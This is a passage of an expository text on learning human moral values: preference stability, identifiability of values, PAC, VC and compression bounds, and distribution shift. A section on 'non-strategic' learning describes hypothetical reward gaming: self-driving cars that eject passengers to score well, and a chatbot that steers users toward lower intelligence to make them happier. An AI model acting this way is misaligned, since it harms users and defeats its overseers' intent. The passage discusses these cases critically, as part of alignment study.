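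In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats such choices as a matter of governance. A system can have a precisely specified objective and be fully transparent, yet serve one group in ways that disadvantage another. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and wants institutions that let the people affected contest the answer.

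### People who change their answers

Disagreement would matter less if a model could learn each person's values separately. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's answers are stable enough for that. Online participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repetition harder to notice. After excluding anyone who had answered fewer than 300 questions, the researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

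The researchers measured stability as the share of occasions on which a person chose the patient they picked more often, so the lowest possible value is 50%. In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% on three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on three pairs designed to divide people. In one of the divisive pairs, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and supported an elderly relative. The other would gain 20 years, had waited three and supported nobody. The two also differed in weight and expected working hours. For this pair, 53% of the answers favoured the patient who had waited longer. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time. The smaller study found more stability, between 90% and 95%, but two of its three pairs meant to divide people didn't divide them much.

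At 86% stability, a survey that asks each question once can contain many errors. If a person answers the same question twice and the answers are independent, they will agree only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

The inconsistency seems to come more from the closeness of the decisions than from carelessness. In the larger study, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair described above. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. To measure closeness, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the weight each person gave each feature, then calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. Answers to the divisive pairs were more stable when the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.43.

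The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. Some participants may have been indifferent between the patients, and an indifferent person can pick different patients on different days without any change in values.

A further analysis suggests that the weights behind people's answers also change between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, agreement was 88% to 89%, below 100% because a single session provides few answers to learn from. Models of different people agreed on 73% to 75%.

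The small measured difference between people's agreement with themselves and with strangers probably understates the real one, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Those models had up to ten times as much data, so they should have been less noisy. The gap between 80% and 88% is a better guide to instability, though it assumes that real people's rules are as easy to fit as the simulated one.

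Random changes of mind tend to cancel out in an average over a large group, but not in a decision aid that learns one doctor's values from one survey. The participants were a small group of Americans with no stake in the outcome, so doctors or kidney patients might be more consistent.

### Choosing the next question

Asking each person more questions would help, but people have limited time and patience. Developers sometimes use active learning, in which a program uses the person's earlier answers to choose a next question that should be especially informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated people with known true weights. Each simulated person compared up to 50 pairs of cases, and each case had 3 to 15 features.

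The researchers tried two methods of active learning. One selected the pair that was hardest to separate using the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, estimated how probable different weights were and selected the question expected to give the most information about them. The researchers then measured how well the fitted model predicted 1,000 new choices, averaged the results over 50 simulated people, and compared them with the results from random questions.

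Both methods did better than random questions when the simulated people chose consistently by adding up weighted features. This advantage could disappear if people's values changed. In one simulation, people began to ignore everything except their most important feature. With five features and a change after 10 comparisons, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questions again within 10 more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both methods did about as well as random questions or worse for the rest of the session, because their questions had been based on answers that no longer applied.

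When noise affected only the final answer, so that close calls were the most likely to flip, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, active learning had almost no advantage. The kidney participants wavered over close calls, which resembles noise in the final answer, but the differences between their sessions suggest that their weights vary too. A developer who expects values to change can count recent answers more heavily, but needs some idea of how and when they will change. Keswani and colleagues did not test their methods on real people.

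### Rules that a weighted sum misses

Many of these models assume that people add up weighted features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out how they decide. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee design rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their choices. On the two pairs that everyone saw, they split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

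Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a single weight per feature cannot represent. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and some participants counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Several ignored small differences in features they considered important, and some wanted to use certain features only to break ties.

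A linear model gives every year of waiting the same weight, w, so the difference between one year and four counts as much as the difference between four and seven. Someone who considers waiting time only once it reaches five years would ignore the first difference but might decide the case on the second. The fitted w will be a compromise that is wrong for both, however many answers the model is trained on. A developer can add a feature for "has waited at least five years" or use a model that learns thresholds, but people's thresholds differ, and a larger hypothesis class needs more answers to fit.

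Participants also gave different reasons for using the same feature. Some thought a long wait mattered because it made the transplant urgent, others because the patient had suffered for longer, and others because it is fair to serve people in order. Some held smoking or drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they thought patients should answer for their past conduct. People with these two reasons might agree about every patient who still smokes but disagree about one who quit ten years ago.

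A forced choice between two patients also doesn't show how unsure a participant is. Four participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their decisions. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and under substantial human oversight.

A model may still predict well without reasoning as people do. In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, random forests, which combine many decision trees and can represent thresholds, matched individual participants' choices 89% to 91% of the time on average. But most of the pairs participants chose between were random combinations of features, and probably included many easy decisions. The twenty people interviewed are too few to show how common each rule is, and people who have to explain a choice may describe a tidier rule than the one they used.

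### Opposite values, same conduct

Suppose someone's values never change, and an observer knows exactly what that person would do in every situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the observer still could not infer what the person values. In statistical terms, the values are not identifiable, because even unlimited data do not single out one explanation of the person's choices.

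The argument separates conduct into two parts. A reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a complete list of what the person does. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows π and has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

Now take any such pair and reverse both parts. Define −p as the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

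(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Reversing both the values we attribute to a person and our account of how she chooses gives an explanation that fits her choices exactly as well as the original. For example, a woman visits a friend in hospital because she promised to. On one explanation, she assigns +1 to keeping the promise and −1 to breaking it, and she chooses the action she values more. On the other, those values are reversed, and she always chooses the action she values least. Both explanations predict the same actions in every case, but a machine that accepted the second would try to help her by breaking her promises.

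Other explanations also fit her choices. She might value nothing and just act as she does. Or she might give a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. In that case she never makes a mistake, and if she misses a bus, she must have wanted to miss it.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Adding a few symbols to a program for p and R turns it into a program for −p and −R, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

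A preference for simplicity may even count against the true explanation. Any program that produces a fitting pair can produce π by applying p to R, so π is not much more complex than the simplest fitting pair. A program for π needs only a short addition to produce the explanation "she values nothing" or "she never makes a mistake". The true explanation has to separate her values from her errors, which takes more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's values would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias.

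Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about opposite values, assuming a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign need only short code. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than its rivals. In support, they point out that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple way to separate values from errors.

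### Assumptions about human error

Nobody would seriously believe that the woman in the hospital was trying to do what she valued least. People regularly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and think machines should use them too.

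The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people are more likely to choose the option with the higher score. The opposite assumption would fit the comparisons equally well, but with the sign of every score reversed. Under the usual assumption, if people's choices follow the model, enough comparisons determine the gap between any two scores.

Choosing between several plausible assumptions is harder. A man says he wants to give up smoking but buys cigarettes every day. He may value smoking more than his health, or he may value his health more and be addicted. Under a model that treats all errors as random, enough purchases will imply that he prefers to smoke, because random errors would not all go the same way. Some researchers instead model a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimate its strength together with the person's values. This works only if the model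 includes the right bias.

Stated reasons are another source of evidence. The smoker can explain that he is addicted, and the interviews about kidneys revealed differences that the choices alone would not have shown. Boerstler and colleagues suggest asking participants to explain their answers to deal with instability, but they did not test this. Explanations also need interpretation, because an observer has to assume that the speaker is sincere and understands his own motives. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions.

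### What uncertain decisions reveal

Some decisions reveal much more about values than others. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, however they weigh freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, people who weigh the two differently will decide differently.

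Their main example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. Treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). The doctor should therefore treat if

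q(1 − c) ≥ (1 − q)c, which simplifies to q ≥ c.

A doctor who starts treating patients at a probability of 10% reveals that they consider missing a heart attack nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. An observer needs about twice as many decisions to halve the error in their estimate of c, and needs fewer overall when many patients have probabilities close to the doctor's threshold. Laidlaw and Russell also show that an observer can sometimes recover c exactly even when the doctor makes mistakes. For instance, the doctor might ignore some test results but make the best use of the rest.

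This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann because Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one and that the doctor tries to keep the expected loss low. These assumptions rule out a doctor with opposite values who always chooses badly. They also assume that the observer knows each patient's probability of a heart attack. Later tests can show whether a patient had a heart attack, but no test can show which of two patients should have received a kidney, so the method applies only to some moral decisions.

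### Ties that leave the best action unchanged

An observer doesn't always need to identify values completely. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the best action unchanged. The doctor's decision has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the doctor treats the patient and whether the patient is having a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell show that only the number c matters for choosing between treatment rules. Many different sets of numerical values for the four outcomes give the same c. An observer can't use the doctor's choices to determine which of these sets is correct, but all of them lead to the same treatment for every patient.

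When several sets of values fit people's choices equally well, whether this is harmless depends on what the system will do with the values. Labellers usually compare chat replies to the same request, so the scores of all replies to one request could rise by the same amount and still fit their choices. This would not change which reply is best, but it would matter if a developer used the scores to find the requests that the chatbot handled worst.

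Choices between guaranteed outcomes leave a more serious ambiguity. If someone always picks the outcome they value more, their choices show how they rank the outcomes but not how much more they value one than another. Three outcomes could be worth 0, 1 and 10 to them, or 0, 9 and 10, and their choices would be the same. The difference matters when they must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so they should take it if the middle outcome is worth 1 and refuse it if the middle outcome is worth 9.

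The different reasons for counting waiting time work in a similar way. If the patient who has waited longest also has the most urgent need, someone who cares about urgency and someone who cares about taking turns will choose the same patient, and a system can learn to make that choice without distinguishing the two reasons. If the patient who has waited longest is stable and a newer patient is close to death, the two reasons favor different patients, and records of cases in which they agreed cannot determine which patient to choose.

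## What does learning theory guarantee about a model trained on moral judgements?

Even when people's verdicts follow a definite pattern, a developer trains a model on only a sample of them. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how far success on a sample guarantees success on new cases. Its guarantees depend on how the developer collected the sample and chose the model.

### Testing a finished model

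The simplest guarantee concerns a model that the developer has finished training. Suppose the developer tests it on m fresh cases, drawn independently from the distribution it will meet in use, and records the share of cases on which it disagrees with the label. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this measured error, L_S, is far from the true error, L_D:

probability that |L_S − L_D| > ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²).

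With 10,000 cases, the right-hand side is 5% when ε is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model disagrees with 7% of the test labels, the developer can be 95% confident that its true error lies between 5.6% and 8.4%. The remaining 5% allows for an unrepresentative sample. The formula does not include the model's size, so the margin is the same for a model with three weights as for a network with billions.

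Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Delphi's developers wrote 259 situations to study changes of context. A random sample of that size would have a margin of 8.4 points, but that margin doesn't apply here because the developers wrote the situations instead of drawing them at random.

The guarantee also fails if the developer used the test cases to choose the model. If 1,024 programs each answer ten yes-or-no moral questions by tossing a coin, there is a 63% chance that at least one answers all ten correctly. Anyone who picks that program and reports its score will claim an error of zero, when its true error is 50%. Training makes a similar selection on a far larger scale when it searches a hypothesis class for a rule that does well on the sample.

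### Choosing from many models

A guarantee for a trained model therefore has to cover every rule that training might have picked. If the class H contains a finite number of rules, |H|, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is no more than the sum of the separate chances, 2|H| exp(−2mε²). Setting this to at most δ, the failure probability we are willing to accept, gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

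With that many examples, the measured error of every rule in the class is within ε of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ. Doubling the number of rules requires only about 140 more examples when ε is 0.05, because the number required grows with the logarithm of |H|.

This reasoning leads to the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the version that *Understanding Machine Learning* calls agnostic, a class is PAC learnable if some learning method has the following property. For any ε and δ there is a sample size at which, whatever the distribution, the learned rule h satisfies

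L_D(h) ≤ (lowest true error of any rule in H) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. "Probably" refers to δ, since the sample might by bad luck contain the same case over and over again. "Approximately" refers to ε, since a finite sample always misses some detail. The comparison with the best rule in the class is necessary because even that rule may do badly. If labellers split 70 to 30 on every case, the lowest possible error is 30%, and a guarantee with ε = 0.05 allows 35%. Valiant's original version promised an error below ε outright, but it assumed that some rule in the class matches every label. That assumption fails as soon as two labellers disagree about the same description.

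For a finite class, suppose every rule's measured error is within ε/2 of its true error. Training selects the rule with the lowest measured error, so that rule's measured error is at most the best rule's measured error, which is at most ε/2 above the best rule's true error. The selected rule's true error is at most ε/2 above its own measured error, and therefore at most ε above the best rule's true error. This guarantee needs four times as many examples as the formula above because the margin is ε/2 instead of ε.

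The formula uses the number of possible rules, which is infinite when weights can take infinitely many values. The textbook's solution is to count only the values a computer can store. At 16 bits per weight, the three-weight model of everyday actions, fitted earlier to twelve examples, has 2⁴⁸ possible settings. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives a required sample of about 7,400 examples.

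Delphi has 11 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they have 2 to the power of 176 billion possible settings, so the formula requires about 24 trillion examples. Delphi's developers had 1.7 million. With that many, the formula gives an ε of about 189. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because the gap between two error rates can never exceed 1. Even 1.7 million overstates the number of independent examples, because most of them are reworded versions of 292,000 rules of thumb.

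Delphi's scores on held-out examples are much better evidence of how well it does on similar cases than a vacuous bound is. The bound is vacuous because it allows for the worst rule that Delphi's 11 billion weights could represent, and training might never select a rule like that. The bound is therefore not evidence that Delphi generalises badly.

### Counting patterns of verdicts

Counting the settings of the weights exaggerates how flexible a model is, because many settings give the same verdicts. The three-weight model has two yes-or-no features, so it can distinguish only four kinds of action. There are 16 ways to assign verdicts to these, and a weighted sum can produce 14 of them. The two it cannot produce are condemning only the actions with exactly one feature and condemning only the actions with both or neither. Replacing 2⁴⁸ with 14 in the formula reduces the requirement from 7,400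 examples to about 1,270.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, extends this idea to infinite classes. A class "shatters" a set of cases if its rules can produce every possible pattern of verdicts on them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. One example is the class of all rules of the form "a guest is rude if more than t minutes late". Depending on t, these rules can give either verdict on any one late guest. But no choice of t makes a guest who was 20 minutes late rude and one who was 60 minutes late considerate. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though t can take infinitely many values.

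*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) explains VC dimension with points on a plane. A straight line can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but no arrangement of four points allows all 16. The class of straight lines therefore has a VC dimension of 3.

With two possible labels, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The computer scientist Steve Hanneke proved in 2016 that, if some rule in the class fits every label, the number of examples that the best learning method needs grows in proportion to

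(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Under the VC bound, allowing for the exceptions that particularists emphasise requires many more examples. With twenty yes-or-no features, the class of weighted sums has a VC dimension of 21. A class that allows a separate verdict for every combination of features has a VC dimension of 2²⁰, or just over a million, and for δ = 0.05 it needs about 44,000 times as many examples. Restricting the class to a few simple principles greatly reduces the data needed, but it excludes the right answer if moral verdicts don't follow such principles. The VC dimension of a large neural network is typically at least as large as its number of weights, so the VC bound for a model like Delphi is vacuous too.

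### No free lunch

No learning method works for every pattern of labels, so a developer can't use one to avoid choosing a restricted class of rules. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which *Understanding Machine Learning* states for any method that learns to assign one of two labels from a sample smaller than half the number of possible cases. For every such method, there is a distribution on which some rule is always right, but the method has at least a 1 in 7 chance of producing a rule with an error of 12.5% or more.

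The proof uses a set of 2m equally likely cases and a sample of m drawn from it, so at least half of the cases are not in the sample. Any prediction the method makes for one of these unseen cases is wrong under exactly half of all possible labellings of the 2m cases. Its error averaged over all labellings is therefore at least a quarter, so its expected error must be at least that high for at least one labelling.

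Stenseke illustrates the theorem with a weather forecast. If each of three days can be sunny or rainy, there are eight possible histories. Every forecasting method is completely right in one history, completely wrong in one, and partly right in the other six. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error of one half.

The same would be true of moral learning if verdicts on different kinds of case were unrelated. Half a million labelled combinations of twenty features would then not help predict the verdicts on the remaining half million or so. Few particularists hold such an extreme view. Dancy, for example, doesn't claim that features change their significance at random.

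Stenseke applies these ideas to virtue ethics, the tradition that puts character before rules or consequences, by considering how many labelled acts of courage a learner must observe before it can recognise courage in new ones. No fixed number is enough for every possible distribution, but the number can be manageable for a particular distribution or with a restricted hypothesis class. The learner then relies on an "inductive bias", its built-in assumptions about which patterns to expect, and Stenseke argues that these assumptions need a moral justification. For example, a developer who describes each act only by the danger involved and the benefit to others has decided that the person's fear is irrelevant to courage.

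Even with enough examples to identify a good rule, a computer may not be able to find it in a reasonable time. If some weighted sum of features matches every label, a standard method finds one quickly. When labels conflict, as moral labels usually do, finding the weighted sum with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take impractically long on large problems. Developers instead minimise a smoother loss, but the PAC guarantee for the rule with the fewest disagreements does not automatically apply to the resulting rule.

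Stenseke concludes from these results, and from others about planning, logic and strategy, that perfect moral machines are impossible. For learning, the theorem supports only the weaker claim that no method learns every conceivable morality. Actual moral verdicts have a lot of structure, and Stenseke accepts that learning can work well under suitable assumptions. He thinks the real problem is justifying those assumptions, and he doubts that a system that depends on them and on existing labels can produce new moral insight.

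### Bounds for very large networks

Learning theorists have found less pessimistic bounds by treating some rules as more plausible than others. Before seeing the labels, the developer gives each rule h a prior probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to no more than 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with a larger margin for the less plausible rules gives, with probability at least 1 − δ for all rules at once,

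|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)].

A natural choice of prior favours rules with short descriptions. If a rule that takes K bits to write down has prior probability 2 to the power −K, then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69K. The bound depends on the compressed size of the trained model, however many weights it had originally, so theorists call it a compression bound.

K can be at most about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes, for a margin of 5 points from 1.7 million independent labels. No useful language model is that small. But a developer may build the prior around an existing language model, provided that its training did not use the moral labels. The 12,000 bits then have to describe only the changes made by moral training, and can hold about 770 numbers of 16 bits each. A smaller pretrained model did well after only 1,400 of Delphi's examples, which suggests that a small change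 might produce much of the benefit of moral training. To turn that into a guarantee, someone would have to compress the change and measure the error of the compressed model. They would also have to check that the pretraining text did not contain the labelled situations, many of which came from Reddit.

PAC-Bayes bounds use the same idea for a whole distribution of models, Q, such as a trained network with random noise added to its weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

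average true error ≤ average measured error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)].

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q from the prior P. If the network still works when noise is added to its weights, Q can stay closer to P. The guarantee is for a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q, so it does not directly cover one with fixed weights.

According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 by searching for the Q that minimised the bound. Later researchers obtained bounds by compressing image classifiers. In 2022, one such bound put the error of MobileViT, a compact network, at no more than 40.9% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. This guarantee is loose, but far better than guessing among ImageNet's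 thousand categories.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) later gave bounds for language models by treating each training document as one independent example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that there are relatively few documents, so the bound is loose unless researchers compress the model so severely that it writes poor text. The 2024 paper counts tokens (words or word fragments) instead. If documents average 1,000 tokens, this multiplies the number of data points by 1,000, which would shrink the square-root term by a factor of about 32 for a model of the same compressed size. Tokens in a passage depend on one another, so the proof needs a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent data. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for models with up to 70 billion weights.

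These guarantees still apply to a compressed model, or one with weights rounded to fewer bits, but a company may deploy the original. The 2025 paper seeks bounds that don't require such changes. A more basic limitation for moral purposes is that the language-model bounds concern how well a model predicts text, and a model lowers its loss by correctly predicting the next word of a racist comment. The paper that presented the 2023 bounds warns that such bounds may not capture biases.

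Testing a model on 10,000 fresh cases gives a tighter estimate of how often it agrees with moral labels than any of these bounds. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why large networks succeed, which Stenseke describes as a paradox because theory has struggled to account for it. Their success is less mysterious if training tends to produce networks that are much simpler than their number of weights suggests.

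### Choosing one acceptable reply

A chatbot only has to give one acceptable reply to a request, not judge every possible reply correctly. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study when a system can learn to give such a reply. They assume that an existing language model produces an acceptable reply to almost any request with probability at least γ. For each training request, the learner sees k replies from the model, each labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". After training, the model produces k replies to a new request, and the learner has to pick an acceptable one.

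The paper defines a new measure of the hypothesis class, the alignment dimension. It uses pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answer the same request. The class shatters d such pairs if, for each of the 2ᵈ ways to choose one reply from every pair, it contains a rule that accepts all the chosen replies and rejects all the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs. The main theorem is that a class is learnable in this setting if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

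The alignment dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose every request has two possible replies, a plain answer and a joke. The plain answer is known to be always acceptable, but the joke is acceptable for some requests and not for others, with no pattern. The VC dimension is infinite because any set of verdicts on the jokes is possible. The alignment dimension is zero because the learner needs no training examples. It picks the plain answer whenever the model has produced one. If all the replies are jokes, it picks the joke, which must be acceptable if any of the replies is.

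In another example, the replies to each request range from mild to blunt, and every reply is acceptable up to some unknown point that varies unpredictably between requests. A rule that labels each reply "acceptable" or "unacceptable" without comparing it with the alternatives will often be wrong about a new request. Choosing the mildest available reply always works if at least one is acceptable. As in Harman's examples of transduction, it helps to look at the particular cases that need a decision. The example does not count against ordinary reward models, because a numerical score could rank mild replies above blunt ones. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how well such scores work in general.

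The paper's own method first learns to compare two replies of which exactly one is acceptable. It then compares every pair among the k replies and picks the one with the most wins. Suppose B of the replies are unacceptable, the rest are acceptable, and every comparison between the two groups is correct. Each acceptable reply wins at least B times, and each unacceptable reply wins at most B − 1 times, so the winner is acceptable.

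The requirements can be severe. If the model produces an acceptable reply 20% of the time and the system may fail on at most 5% of requests, the theorem requires 19 replies per request. Those replies form 171 pairs, and for the proof to hold, the learned comparison can be wrong on only about one pair in 6,800. The number of training requests grows with k² and with the alignment dimension.

A finite dimension can also be enormous. Any class of networks with a fixed number of 16-bit weights is finite, so its alignment dimension is finite. But for 11 billion weights, the theorem by itself guarantees only that the dimension is at most 176 billion.

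The theorem assumes that the true standard of acceptability belongs to the class and gives every reply a definite yes or no. Disagreement between labellers about a reply does not fit this assumption. Hanneke and colleagues also point out that developers usually collect only two replies per request and ask which is better, but they leave learning from such comparisons as an open problem.

### What even a perfect bound leaves out

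Even if a theorem proved that a model's true error was exactly 1%, most of that error could fall on the gravest cases. If 20 cases in 10,000 involve serious violence, testing on those 20 alone gives a margin of 30 points under Hoeffding's inequality, which is enough to detect a total failure but not to establish a low error rate. A developer can weight grave mistakes more heavily in the loss. But if the worst mistake counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, keeping the same absolute margin takes up to 10,000 times as many cases, because the number needed grows with the square of the largest possible loss.

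The guarantee also assumes that the model will be used on cases from the same distribution as the sample, which may easily stop being true with new users or new situations. It limits only the model's disagreement with the labels, so a model with a very low error could still share the labellers' prejudices or rely on an incidental detail such as the mention of a hospital.

### Is learning from data "non-strategic"?

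Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a different kind of guarantee in 2020. They asked which learning methods could lead a system to change the world in order to score well, which they call strategic behaviour. In their example, a fleet of self-driving cars learns from experience and is rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving at the legal speed and moving smoothly. The cars all stop, wait for the confused passengers to get out, lock their doors and drive away empty at the legal speed. They score very well because the reward doesn't include carrying passengers.

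The theorem concerns a "buffered environment", a simulation or other setting separate from the real world. A verifier decides whether the sequence of states in that environment is in line with human interests. A learner is non-strategic if it learns in a buffered environment and the system it produces leads to acceptable sequences there with probability at least 1 − δ. By the theorem, learning from a fixed dataset is non-strategic.

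In the proof, the environment picks a stored example (x, y) at random. The model receives x and gives an answer, and its reward is minus the loss. The answer has no effect on which example comes next, so every model gets the same sequence of cases and labels. The verifier receives only those cases and labels, so if it accepts them for one model, it accepts them for every model.

The proof shows that supervised training gives a model no way to lower its loss by influencing what appears in the dataset. But it provides no assurance about the model's moral verdicts, because the verifier has no access to the model's answers. A model that labelled every act of torture "acceptable" would pass as easily as one that labelled them all correctly.

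Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that a system trained only on data can lead to harm once people use it, for instance when successful self-driving cars put professional drivers out of work and cause social unrest. They classify such harm as either malicious use or a "butterfly effect", an unintended consequence that any technology may have, and on that basis they call learning from data "safe". That word is too strong, because a model's answers can cause harm directly even when it is used exactly as its developer intended, as when a hospital follows a model that wrongly gives some patients low priority.

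The theorem does not extend to reinforcement learning in the real world, where a system can raise its reward by changing what happens. The paper imagines a chatbot that learns from hundreds of millions of users and is rewarded for making people happy. The chatbot might discover that less intelligent people are happier and steer its conversations accordingly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a second theorem, for reinforcement learning in a simulation. It assumes that a person can always tell whether a simulated sequence is acceptable. If the person reviews at least ln(1/ν)/δ random sequences and accepts all of them, then with probability at least 1 − ν, the system's rate of unacceptable sequences is no more than δ. To be 95% confident that at most one sequence in 100 is unacceptable, the person has to review 300 sequences. For at most one in a million, the person has to review three million.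 The assumption may fail, because someone reading the happy chatbot's conversations might never notice that its users were becoming less intelligent. In the real world, even producing the sequences for review could be dangerous.

For present-day chat models, the first theorem covers at most the stages of training before reinforcement learning. A similar proof would work when developers reward single replies to a fixed list of requests, because the replies don't change the list. It would again leave out the replies, including any that exploit mistakes in the reward model. The argument no longer works in a long conversation, or when the model can run programs and send messages, because the model's own actions then affect what it sees next.

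## What happens when the model meets cases unlike its training data?

Learning theory's usual guarantees assume that a model is used on the same mix of cases it was trained on, which is rarely true of moral judgement. For example, a model trained on one-line descriptions may be applied to months of a manager's email. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Theorists can bound the extra error it causes, but the bound depends on facts that developers usually don't have, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

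### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained on one distribution will do well on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on current users' email and then given to a new user, who receives different messages. For every rule h in the hypothesis class, they proved that

L_new(h) ≤ L_old(h) + ½d + λ.

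L_old(h) is the rule's error on cases like those in training, and L_new(h) is its error on the new ones. The second term, ½d, measures how far the two distributions differ. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of the old cases and some fraction of the new ones, and ½d is the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old-case error and new-case error that any single rule in the class achieves.

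The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. On a new case, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new cases is at most ½d higher than on old ones. On an old case they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most L_old(h) + L_old(h*). Adding h*'s error rate on new cases to the limit on disagreement there gives the bound. For example, suppose a model gets 7% of the old cases wrong and ½d is 10 percentage points. If the best joint rule gets 2% of the old cases and 4% of the new ones wrong, the model gets at most 7 + 10 + 2 + 4 = 23% of the new cases wrong.

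Suppose a developer trains a model on one-line descriptions and wants to use it on long, real situations. Fresh labelled descriptions give a good estimate of the first term. Estimating the second term doesn't require labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that a developer can estimate this kind of divergence by training a program to tell old cases from new ones, because the divergence is large if the program succeeds. Here it would succeed easily, since the new cases are much longer. A large neural network can represent two rules that give the same verdict on every short text and different verdicts on every long one, so ½d reaches 100 percentage points and the bound is vacuous. As with Delphi, a vacuous bound is not evidence that the model will fail.

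A narrower hypothesis class can make the second term smaller, but it usually makes the third larger. If the rules can use only two features, such as whether someone broke a promise and whether there was an emergency, the length of the text makes no difference. But real situations have many other relevant features, so even the best of these rules may do badly on them, and λ will be large.

Estimating λ requires labels for the new cases, and a developer with enough of those can measure the model's error on them directly. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small. This assumption is reasonable for spam, because users mostly agree about what spam is, but less so for morality. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a model may fail to adapt even if the divergence is zero. Suppose people in two countries face the same situations but give opposite verdicts on 30% of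 them. Any single rule's errors in the two countries then add up to at least 30%, and a developer with labels only from the first country can't tell which verdicts differ in the second.

A developer with only a few labels for the new cases can combine them with the old data. Ben-David and colleagues minimise α times the error on the new examples plus (1 − α) times the error on the old ones. The best α depends on the divergence between the old and new data and on the number of examples of each. In a test that classified opinions as positive or negative, intermediate values of α did better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

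### Equal test scores, different behaviour

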